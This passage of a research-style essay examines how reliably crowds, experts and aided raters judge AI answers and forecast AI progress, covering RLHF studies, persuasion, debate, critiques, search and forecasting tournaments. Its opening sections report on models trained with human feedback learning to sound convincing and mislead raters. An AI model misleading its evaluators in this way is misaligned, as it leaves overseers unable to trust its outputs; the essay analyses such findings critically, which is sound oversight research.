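The models in this experiment were small and are now several years old. A more serious objection is to how Wen and colleagues trained them. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that their code cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage. The reading model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. In a rerun of the original set-up, it chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

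Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original experiment had shown no gain. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from providing the full text. Even with the shortened passages, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, which suggests that the original result also depended on the older model or other details.

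Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, since people with little time can't check long passages either. That accurately describes many raters, but a company training a model to answer questions about a text would normally let the model see it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when a model can't learn the right answer than of what ordinary training does.

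Chandna and colleagues' criticism is incomplete because they fixed only the reading task with the Arena reward and used no human raters. They found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they did not rerun that experiment. A model that is right 72% of the time still gives wrong answers, and the table of subtle and obvious errors shows how those could become harder to catch while accuracy improves. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products that companies optimised for users' reactions.

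### Confidence mistaken for accuracy

Raters can also miss errors because of an answer's tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave AI models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if they barely knew the subject, or with authority. Paid online workers then looked for factual errors and were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table leaves out the models' refusals.

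| Instruction to the model | Answers with a factual error, according to the crowd | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd ranked the three answer styles for accuracy in exactly the wrong order. It rated assertive answers the most accurate, but the researchers found the most errors in them. The cautious answers may have been more accurate partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but that doesn't explain why the crowd reported fewer errors as the actual number rose.

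The aggregation rule may have made the crowd look worse than its members. In the paper's first experiment, which had a similar design, Hosking and colleagues pooled four judgements of each answer by taking the most common one. If each of four raters has an independent 20% chance of noticing an error, at least one will notice it 59% of the time, but three or more will do so less than 3% of the time. An organiser who wants to find errors should look at every objection instead of counting votes, although this means examining more false alarms.

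Raters who gave an overall score instead of looking for errors paid little attention to accuracy. A refusal to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. The correlation between assertiveness and overall quality was 0.68. Training a model on such scores may make it more confident without making it more accurate. Hosking and colleagues saw a hint of this in Llama 2, which was more assertive than a rival model at the same perceived quality, but the two models also differed in other ways.

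### What persuasion experiments add

Newer models can be very persuasive when people ask them to be. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for hours, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

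The AI's advantage seems to come from saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also poor at detecting falsehoods. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the speaker had "lied or made things up".

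Participants were giving an opinion on policy, which has no answer key, and nobody asked or paid them to look for errors, so the result doesn't show that these models could talk raters into accepting any wrong answer. A programmer who can run the AI's program can check it regardless of how well the AI argues for it. Among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

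The experiments show that a rater's feeling of having learned a lot is a poor sign of accuracy, since false claims produced it as readily as true ones. They also give a reason not to let a system explain its own work to the people judging it, or at least to limit the length of its explanations. A system that talks to every member of a crowd can shift all their judgements in the same direction.

### From what people saw to what they didn't

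A rater may correctly judge every answer she sees, but she sees only a few of the answers a system could give. To say what the system can do, she must guess how it would perform on other tasks. Such guesses often work for people. For example, somebody who can solve a differential equation can almost certainly add fractions. AI systems have a less familiar mixture of strengths and weaknesses, so the same reasoning can go wrong.

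When people see a respondent get one question right or wrong, they change their belief about whether the same respondent would get another question right. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the rule they use a *human generalization function*. The researchers collected about 19,000 such judgements on 79 tasks from two large collections of test questions. Language-processing software could partly predict the judgements, which means that people generalise in consistent ways. They are therefore likely to make the same mistakes about an AI system that doesn't fit the pattern they expect.

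Vafa and colleagues then compared models on the questions people would choose to use them for. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones, because people who saw them succeed went on to rely on them for questions the models got wrong.

A stronger model can leave its users worse off even if it is better at both easy and hard tasks. Suppose there are 100 tasks of each kind, a success gains 1 point, and a mistake loses 10. A weak model gets 95% of the easy tasks right. It fails so visibly on hard tasks that people use it only for easy ones, and they score 95 − 50 = 45 points. A stronger model gets 98% of the easy tasks and 80% of the hard ones right. It succeeds at most of what people see, so they use it for everything. They gain 78 points on the easy tasks and lose 120 on the hard ones, for a total of −42.

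The hundred viewers face the same problem. A person who delivers working software after a week has probably understood the brief and tested unusual cases, and can probably explain the code to a colleague. Viewers who credit the AI system with these abilities are judging it as they would a programmer, but the video showed only that the program ran.

### Would experts do better?

Replacing the crowd with experts should catch errors that others miss, but the experts may not agree on what counts as an error. Wilde and colleagues recruited specialists to assess AI answers about news and measured their agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

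| Question for the experts | Alpha |
|---|---|
| What type of source does the answer cite? | 0.83 |
| Is the answer politically neutral? | 0.72 |
| Is the source a state-controlled news outlet? | 0.69 |
| In which direction does a partisan answer lean? | 0.65 |
| Does the evidence support this factual claim? | 0.39 |

The experts agreed more about neutrality than about facts. For neutrality, they had a detailed flowchart that broke a vague question into a series of narrower ones. Most disagreements about factual claims concerned how strictly to read the wording. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and two experts who know the same facts can still disagree about whether "most" is accurate.

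An alpha of 0.39 also sounds worse than it is. About a fifth of the claims in that test were false. Two experts who each called a fifth of the claims false would agree on 68% of them by chance, and an alpha of 0.39 corresponds to agreement on about 80%. If their errors were independent and equally common for true and false claims, each expert would be right about 89% of the time, and a majority of three about 97% of the time. But we can't tell from agreement alone whether their errors are independent. If the experts differ mainly in how strict they are, taking a vote identifies their profession's usual standard more than it corrects mistakes.

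Experts also miss errors. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the automated judge had marked false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. For instance, experts had marked as true a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), from Forum AI, the company that built NewsBench, makes a general case for using experts. It states that crowds fail at tasks that need specialist knowledge, such as judging medical advice, but it does not test lay raters on those tasks. Hosking and colleagues made a more direct comparison and found a large gap between the crowd and careful checkers. However, the checkers were the researchers themselves, who were not specialists in every subject the answers covered,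 so some of the gap probably reflects effort more than expertise.

Time may matter as much as knowledge. In the reading task of Wen and colleagues, groups of three to five people with no time limit determined the correct answers. The raters whom the model misled were also experienced readers, but they had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 4,000 words). The student programmers could have written simple programs themselves, yet with ten minutes to check, they still accepted nearly half of the trained model's faulty programs as correct.

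Experts also need to have learned from their mistakes. Goldfarb and colleagues cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded in 2009 that expert intuition is trustworthy only where events follow regular patterns and experts have had long practice with feedback. A programmer who reviews code for a living meets both conditions to some extent, because she finds out when a program she approved breaks. Someone who judges whether a new AI system could cause a catastrophe has had no comparable feedback. They may know far more than the hundred viewers about how the system works and still have little evidence that their predictions of disaster are accurate.

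## Which aids help raters check a claim?

An organiser who can't find better raters can give the existing ones more help. A *due diligence aid* is anything that helps a rater examine the evidence for a claim. A search engine gives raters more evidence, while a written critique or a debate points out weaknesses in the evidence they already have. An organiser can also screen claims before the crowd sees them, or require the people behind a claim to disclose facts about it. Most tests of these aids use news articles, reading questions or crowdfunding campaigns, because these give researchers something to score raters against.

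### How well crowds do without help

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) took 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article for up to half an hour. On Mechanical Turk, 1,128 Americans rated 20 articles each after reading only the headline and opening lines. They spent about 36 seconds on each rating.

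The three professional fact-checkers often disagreed. They all put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49% of the time, and their accuracy ratings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.62. The average rating of 22 laypeople who also saw the publisher's name correlated at 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average. Allen and colleagues conclude that a small, politically balanced crowd can match professionals, at about 90 cents per article for ten raters.

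That comparison makes the crowd look better than it is, because the average of three fact-checkers is less noisy than a single fact-checker's ratings and therefore easier to agree with. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with the three as much as they agreed with each other, her ratings would correlate at about 0.72 with their average. Allen and colleagues also had four professional journalists check the same articles, and the two professional panels correlated at 0.81, so a second professional panel was clearly better than the crowd, though the crowd was good for the price.

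The crowd was also less accurate on articles the fact-checkers disagreed about, where help would be most useful. A crowd of 26 correctly classified about 83% of articles as true or not true when the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74% when they were not, although part of that drop reflects doubt about the right answer. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023), a thesis based on thousands of lay judgements, likewise concludes that non-experts often agree with experts and that their judgements improve over time.

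Allen and colleagues tested a simple aid, the publisher's name, by showing it to only half of the laypeople rating each article. Seeing the name raised the correlation between the laypeople's ratings and the fact-checkers' by 0.03 to 0.06. Given one true article and one that was not true, a crowd of 26 rated the true one higher 86% of the time with the name and 83% without it.

Even a modest improvement matters if people act on the crowd's verdict. *Trust the crowd*, an experiment with claims about homelessness, reports that a crowd's fact-check reduces readers' confidence in misinformation as much as an expert's does, so a mistaken verdict from a crowd may be just as persuasive.

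### Searching for more evidence

The evidence conflicts on whether sending raters to a search engine helps. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), by Paul Resnick and three colleagues, compared three ways of judging 374 articles. Some raters only viewed the article. Others also had to search for evidence and link to the best they found, and a third group reviewed links that the searchers had collected. Both kinds of research reduced disagreement between liberals and conservatives, and individual searching brought the crowd closest to journalists' judgements. A panel of 16 or more searchers predicted another journalist's rating better than a panel of three journalists did. Resnick told the University of Michigan that crowd judgements could substitute for journalists' judgements, but only if the raters searched first.

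Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, found that searching made people more likely to believe false articles. They ran five experiments with popular articles, mostly published in the previous two or three days, and used the most common verdict of six professional fact-checkers as the correct answer. The table shows how much searching changed the share of people who rated an article as true.

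| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Searchers compared with a control group | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. As 2, but months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As 2, on COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5. Searchers compared with a control group, searching compulsory | +10.7 | +15 |

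When people searched, their belief in both true and false articles rose in every experiment, whereas a helpful search would have lowered belief in the false ones. In experiments 1 and 5, belief in true articles rose slightly more, so searchers may have become a little better at telling them apart. In the other three, belief in false articles rose more. Those three had no group that rated an article twice without searching, so rating it a second time could account for part of the change. But the changes were mostly for the worse. In experiment 2, 17.6% of people who had correctly rated a false article as false switched to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it true switched to false.

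In experiment 5, a browser extension recorded what the searchers saw. Of the people who looked up a false article, 38% got at least one unreliable news site in their results, compared with 15% of those who looked up a true one. When people pasted in the false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. For a misleading article that warned of an "engineered famine", 63% of searches that included the full phrase returned an unreliable site, but none of those that contained "famine" without "engineered" did. Aslett and colleagues use the term *data void* for cases like this, where a search engine finds little on a topic or phrase except low-quality sources that agree with each other.

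Searchers who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe false articles than people who hadn't searched, but they were no more sceptical of them either. That comparison is weaker than the experiment itself, because people chose their own search terms and those who chose well may differ in other ways. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found a more encouraging effect. Among 104 people who watched misleading videos and then searched online, the average credibility of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9 on the study's index. These viewers had doubted the videos before they searched, so they may have looked for reasons to reject them.

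Resnick's result and that of Aslett and colleagues conflict partly because of how each was measured. A correlation doesn't change when every rating rises by the same amount. If searching added half a point to every article's rating, the crowd's correlation with the journalists would stay the same, but more false articles would cross any fixed line between "false" and "true". Searching could therefore improve how a crowd ranks articles and still increase belief in the false ones. The tasks also differed, since Resnick's searchers had to produce a link that they could defend. An organiser who asks for ratings can correct a general rise by moving the line, provided that some articles with known answers show where it should be, but this correction is harder with yes-or-no votes.

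In experiment 1, about 30% of the control group rated a false article as true, and searching raised this to about 36%. A majority vote would still be right about a typical false article, but it would be wrong about one that almost half of the raters believed before searching.

Someone who watches the demonstration video and then searches for the AI system may well fall into a data void, because the system's name and the slogans in the announcement are new phrases, and most pages that contain them will repeat what the company said. Five such pages look like independent confirmation but add no evidence to the video. Searching for independent tests of the system or complaints from its users would be more useful, if any exist. The organiser could also search and give everyone the same links, but this worked less well than individual searching in Resnick's experiment, and it makes the whole crowd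 depend on one person's choice of sources.

### Critiques that point to flaws

Raters can also miss an error in material they already have. As calculated in the previous section, a rater who checks three of an answer's 17 claims at random has an 18% chance of finding the only false one. If a critic instead picks three suspicious claims for her to check, and the false one is among them 60% of the time, her chance rises to 60%.

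In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained an AI model to write short critiques of text summaries, then showed them to some of the people who were looking for flaws in the summaries. Those people found about 50% more flaws than people who saw no critiques. The critiques also helped with summaries that people had written to mislead. However, the researchers found signs that models can recognise flaws without putting them into words, so a critique that lists no flaws is weak evidence that there are none.

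*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes a model trained to find bugs in computer code. Contractors inserted bugs into AI-written programs and described each one, so the researchers had a list of known bugs to check against. A model trained on these examples caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. On naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the model also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with the model reported fewer of these false bugs than the model did alone, and caught about as many real ones.

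An aid can help raters find more flaws and still lead to worse verdicts, so counting only the flaws they find can exaggerate its benefit. Suppose 20 of 100 programs are faulty. Working alone, a rater rejects 8 of the faulty programs and 4 of the 80 sound ones, so she makes 16 mistakes. With a critic that raises many false alarms, she rejects 14 faulty programs and 16 sound ones. She catches 75% more faulty programs but makes 22 mistakes. An organiser should therefore test a critic on both sound and faulty work, and count both kinds of mistake.

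### Debates before a judge

A rater who sees only one side's argument may be persuaded by it. In a *debate*, two people or AI systems argue for opposite answers and can point out each other's mistakes, while the rater acts as judge.

Most experiments on debate use multiple-choice questions about long stories. The debaters can read the whole story, but the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote. This imitates a situation in which an AI system knows more than the person supervising it. The experimenters can still check whether debate makes the judges more accurate, because people who have read the story carefully have already settled the answers.

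| Experiment | Judges | Comparison condition | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (2023) | people | a single adviser | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | people | no help | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | AI models | no help | 48% | 76% |

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al.) compared debates between humans with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, and that answer is correct in only half of cases. The debates were 68% as long as the consultancies. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al.) used AI debaters.

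The 28-point gain in Khan and colleagues' experiment combines two kinds of help. Judges of a debate hear an opposing argument, but they also see quotations from a story that judges without help know nothing about. An earlier experiment suggests that the quotations matter a great deal. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people one written argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not improve accuracy, but passages that other people had selected from the story did. The ten-point difference that Michael and colleagues found is better evidence for debate itself, because their single advisers could also quote the story.

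Debate has since helped people judge claims they already have opinions about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people judge factual claims about COVID-19 after talking either to two opposing AI advisers or to one. Accuracy was about 10 points higher with debate. People with mainstream beliefs improved more than sceptics, but sceptics also improved.

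These results only partly apply to AI capabilities. In the reading experiments, one debater always has the right answer, and the judge could find it by reading the story. With a new AI system, both sides may be wrong, and the judge may lack training that quotations can't replace. Debate about the demonstration video would help most if both sides could quote from the uncut recording. A critic could then show viewers the two hours in which an engineer repaired the program. If neither side has the recording, the debate can only raise suspicion that something is missing.

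Judges of the same debate see the same evidence, so a debate that the wrong side wins may mislead most of them at once. Splitting the crowd among several debates with different debaters is safer.

### Screening before the crowd decides

Crowdfunding platforms can remove weak or fraudulent campaigns before anyone can back them. In *The Role of Due Diligence in Crowdfunding Platforms*, Cumming, Johan and Zhang (2019) studied platforms' use of background checks, site visits, credit checks and similar measures. Platforms that did more due diligence had a higher share of successful campaigns, attracted more fundraisers and backers, and raised more money.

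This is a comparison between platforms, not an experiment, so the cause is uncertain. A platform with more money can afford better checks and better advertising. "Successful" means that a campaign reached its funding goal, not that the company later delivered what it promised. Screening could produce this result even if backers learned nothing from it, because rejecting hopeless campaigns raises a platform's success rate.

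Backers may also check less themselves when they believe the platform has already checked. Allen and colleagues describe a similar problem on social media, the *implied truth effect*. When some false articles carry a warning, readers may assume that articles without one have passed a check. A platform that screens only for fraud should therefore tell backers that it hasn't tested whether the product works.

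### Disclosure on Kickstarter

A platform can require people who make a claim to disclose relevant information, instead of checking the claim itself. On 29 August 2023, the crowdfunding site Kickstarter began to require creators to state whether and how they had used AI in their projects. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, analysed 35,832 projects that ended in the year before or the year after. They used keywords to identify AI-related projects and compared how funding changed for those projects and for the others. This removes any trend that affected all projects equally.

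After the rule, AI-related projects raised 39.8% less money and attracted 23.9% fewer backers than if they had followed the same trend as other projects. They went from raising about 25% more than otherwise similar projects to raising about 25% less. The two groups had moved in parallel during the year before the rule, which makes it more plausible that the rule caused the change, although the public might also have turned against AI at about that time.

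The 39.8% figure is an average over all keyword-matched projects that ended after the rule, including those that didn't disclose AI use, so it doesn't measure the effect of disclosure alone. The keywords matched about 5,300 projects over the two years, but only 1,220 projects stated that they had used AI. If the keywords matched at the same rate before and after the rule, fewer than four in ten of the matched projects that ended after it carried a disclosure. Bai, Yao and Xu (2026), in *The Transparency Penalty Unraveled*, looked at disclosures directly in a sample of 41,073 Kickstarter projects and also found lower funding for projects that disclosed AI use, with a smaller penalty for AI-made images than for AI-written text. But weaker creators may rely on AI more often, so this association doesn't show how much of the penalty comes from the disclosure itself.

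Lower funding doesn't show that backers judged the projects better. Testing that would require tracking whether the projects that lost backers were also the ones that failed to deliver. If the rule reduced funding for good and bad projects equally, backers became more cautious but no more accurate. Much of what creators disclosed may also have had little to do with quality. For example, knowing that a creator used AI to write the campaign text is almost no help in predicting whether a board game will arrive on time.

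Wang and Liang's own experiments give a reason for doubt. They took disclosures from real campaigns, used ChatGPT to change one feature, and asked people to rate their willingness to pledge on a seven-point scale. Of 318 participants, they analysed the 266 who had noticed the intended feature.

| Feature of the disclosure | Willingness to pledge when low | When high |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of AI involvement | 4.6 | 1.9 |
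| Clear and specific explanation | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Personal, sincere tone | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Very enthusiastic tone | 4.6 | 3.2 |

It is reasonable for backers to respond to a clear explanation, because it gives them useful information. But a sincere tone changed their willingness to pledge just as much, and anyone can ask a chatbot for one. When the person who benefits from a claim also writes the disclosure, part of the disclosure's effect will come from how it is written. A list of specific questions, such as how many attempts failed and whether anyone edited the video, would leave less room for style.

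### When everyone uses the same aid

An aid can make every rater more accurate and still make the crowd's average less accurate. Suppose each of 100 raters makes an independent error with a variance of 1, so the error of their average has a variance of 0.01. All of them then consult the same AI model, which is as accurate as one rater, and move halfway to its answer. Each rater's error variance falls to 0.5, because each answer is now the average of two independent estimates. But all the raters now share the model's error, so averaging their answers can't cancel it, and the variance of the crowd's error rises from 0.01 to about 0.25.

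The outlook is better if the raters already share errors. The table assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to theirs.

| Crowd of 100 | Help | One rater's error variance | The crowd's error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent raters | none | 1 | 0.01 |
| Independent raters | model as accurate as one rater | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Correlation of 0.2 | none | 1 | 0.21 |
| Correlation of 0.2 | model as accurate as one rater | 0.5 | 0.30 |
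| Correlation of 0.2 | model with half a rater's error variance | 0.38 | 0.18 |

A shared aid is therefore worth having when it is much better than the individual raters and the crowd had little diversity to begin with. If the model was trained on the same articles the raters read, its errors will resemble theirs and the gain will be smaller than in the last row.

Asking raters to use different models may not help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, forecast 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro estimates that the three models together are worth about 1.3 independent ones, but the formula for the effective number of raters gives 1.18. Averaging the three would reduce the error variance by only about 15%, compared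 with 67% for three independent models. In the example with independent raters, splitting the crowd evenly between three such models would lower the variance of the crowd's error only from 0.25 to 0.21.

Some models may have seen the answers during training, so Spiro left out the 27% of questions that all three models answered correctly and with extreme confidence. This hardly changed the correlation.

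The models' errors could have a correlation of 0.77 even if the models didn't think alike, because Spiro calculates each error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast, so every forecaster's error contains the same unpredictable outcome. If two people independently chose probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2, for events that happen 40% of the time, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, but those figures come from earlier research and not from the same 568 questions. The high correlation does show that averaging the models removes little error. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake.

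Spiro also looked for signs that such mistakes had spread to people. He checked whether the community's forecasts had moved towards the models' answers on 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They had, but no more than one would expect from forecasters who were learning the truth. The remaining effect was 0.023 (95% confidence interval −0.027 to 0.073).

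This result is weak evidence that people were unaffected. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough, but by his own figures, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 1,300. He also compared forecasts from just before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, when few people had had time to form a habit of asking a chatbot. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to a chatbot, because their pooled forecasts had a Brier score of 0.084 (lower is better), while the best of the three models scored 0.161. People who know less about a question, like the hundred viewers of the video, have more reason to adopt a model's answer and are less able to notice when it is wrong.

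An organiser should record each rater's answer before and after the rater uses an aid, as with a discussion. If a few of the questions have known answers, the organiser can compare the two sets of answers to those questions to see whether the aid improved the crowd's pooled answer.

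## How accurate have crowds been about future AI capabilities and risks?

Unlike the viewers of the video, forecasters can eventually find out whether they were right, provided that the question is precise enough to have an answer. Several crowds have made forecasts about AI that can now be checked. Some of the best-documented come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022.

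### The tournament and its scores

The 169 participants were 80 *superforecasters*, people with proven records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 *domain experts*, who worked on AI, pandemics, nuclear war or other threats to humanity. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the participants first forecast alone and then joined groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Each group of superforecasters later merged with a group of experts, and the members debated again before submitting new forecasts. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

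By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
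| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% gives a Brier score of 0.95 and a forecast of 8.6% gives 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

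Forecasters made the same mistake in an earlier experiment, in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. The superforecasters missed by the widest margin, and their forecasts were still too low in the second year, by which time machine learning researchers had improved. The crowd on Metaculus, a site anyone can join, was among the best calibrated. It did better than the selected group of superforecasters, perhaps because many of its members follow AI closely.

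Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions in the tournament. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. If taking the median had improved the public sample's accuracy by the same amount, the public median would still have been less accurate than a typical participant's own forecasts.

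Individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. There is weak evidence that the pooled forecasts beat the first formula, but none that they beat the second. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, so forecasts of little change usually scored well. A good overall score in this tournament is therefore weak evidence that someone can forecast a fast-changing field.

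### How many tests did the forecasters fail?

The experts gave all four AI results higher probabilities than the superforecasters did, which looks like strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. Each result can be simplified to an event that either happens or doesn't. If the four events were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' numbers and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. The results would then favour the experts by 65 to 1.

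But the four events are not independent, because much the same advances in language models probably led to all of them. In the extreme case, any system good enough to win Olympiad gold would also achieve the other three results. The probability of all four would then be the probability of the gold alone, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts, and the results would favour the experts by less than 4 to 1. The actual strength of the evidence is probably somewhere between this and what four independent events would provide.

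The experts may also have done better on AI because they expected more technical progress of every kind. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air that year, the experts' median was 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. A general tendency to expect progress would explain the experts' results in both fields without any special insight into AI. This explanation is less convincing if different experts answered the AI and climate questions.

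### A panel with repeated surveys

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys the same kinds of people about AI. It began with more than 300 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the public participants had been especially engaged in earlier research. The institute weights the public's answers to represent the country, but weighting may not remove the difference between people who enjoy forecasting surveys and people who wouldn't complete one.

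Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. The median forecast therefore does not show the wide range of opinion in the group. In the first three surveys, the public sample expected less AI progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons.

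The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey asked about METR's time horizon at 80% success rather than 50%.

| Group | Median forecast of the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Median year in which it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
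| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

When the survey opened, the record 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was above the public's median forecast for the end of the year, more than seven months away, and within half an hour of the other two medians. Anyone who answered in the last three days could have seen this result before making a forecast.

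The forecasts for 2026 and for the eight-hour milestone also fit together poorly. To go from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December, the horizon has to double about every seven months, and at that rate it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Even at the slower pace implied by the public's forecast of 3 hours, it would reach eight hours by the end of 2027, ten years before the public's own median date. The forecasters may have had reasons to expect a sharp slowdown, or they may have doubted that METR could go on measuring such long tasks. Many people also find it hard to extrapolate steady doubling, and a crowd that shares this difficulty will predict progress that is too slow.

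METR's November update points to faster growth. Faisal relays a doubling time of about 3.6 months, but he doesn't give the success rate behind it or behind the working week that he reports for current models. If both figures refer to the 50% horizon, METR's S-shaped curve allows a rough conversion. A model succeeds 80% of the time where *a* − *b* log *t* equals log 4, so

80% horizon = 50% horizon × exp(−log 4 / *b*).

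If *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of 10 hours. AI would then have reached the eight-hour milestone before every group's median date. If *b* is 0.6, the 80% horizon would be only about 4 hours, still above all three medians for the end of 2026. The calculation depends on a second-hand figure and an assumed slope, so it suggests but doesn't prove that the forecasts were too low.

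In an earlier LEAP survey, from November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI model would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But the set contained only 15 problems, as a reader noted in a comment on the article. GPT-5.2 therefore solved five, and each problem is worth almost seven percentage points. Earlier models had together solved three of the 15, though no single model had solved more than one.

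### When every group leans the same way

The 2026 forecasts of experts and superforecasters were almost identical. Their agreement would be strong evidence if they had reached it separately, but both groups could see the same METR chart and record of past progress. If the two groups' errors have a correlation of 0.8, they count as only 1.1 independent groups under the formula for the effective number of raters.

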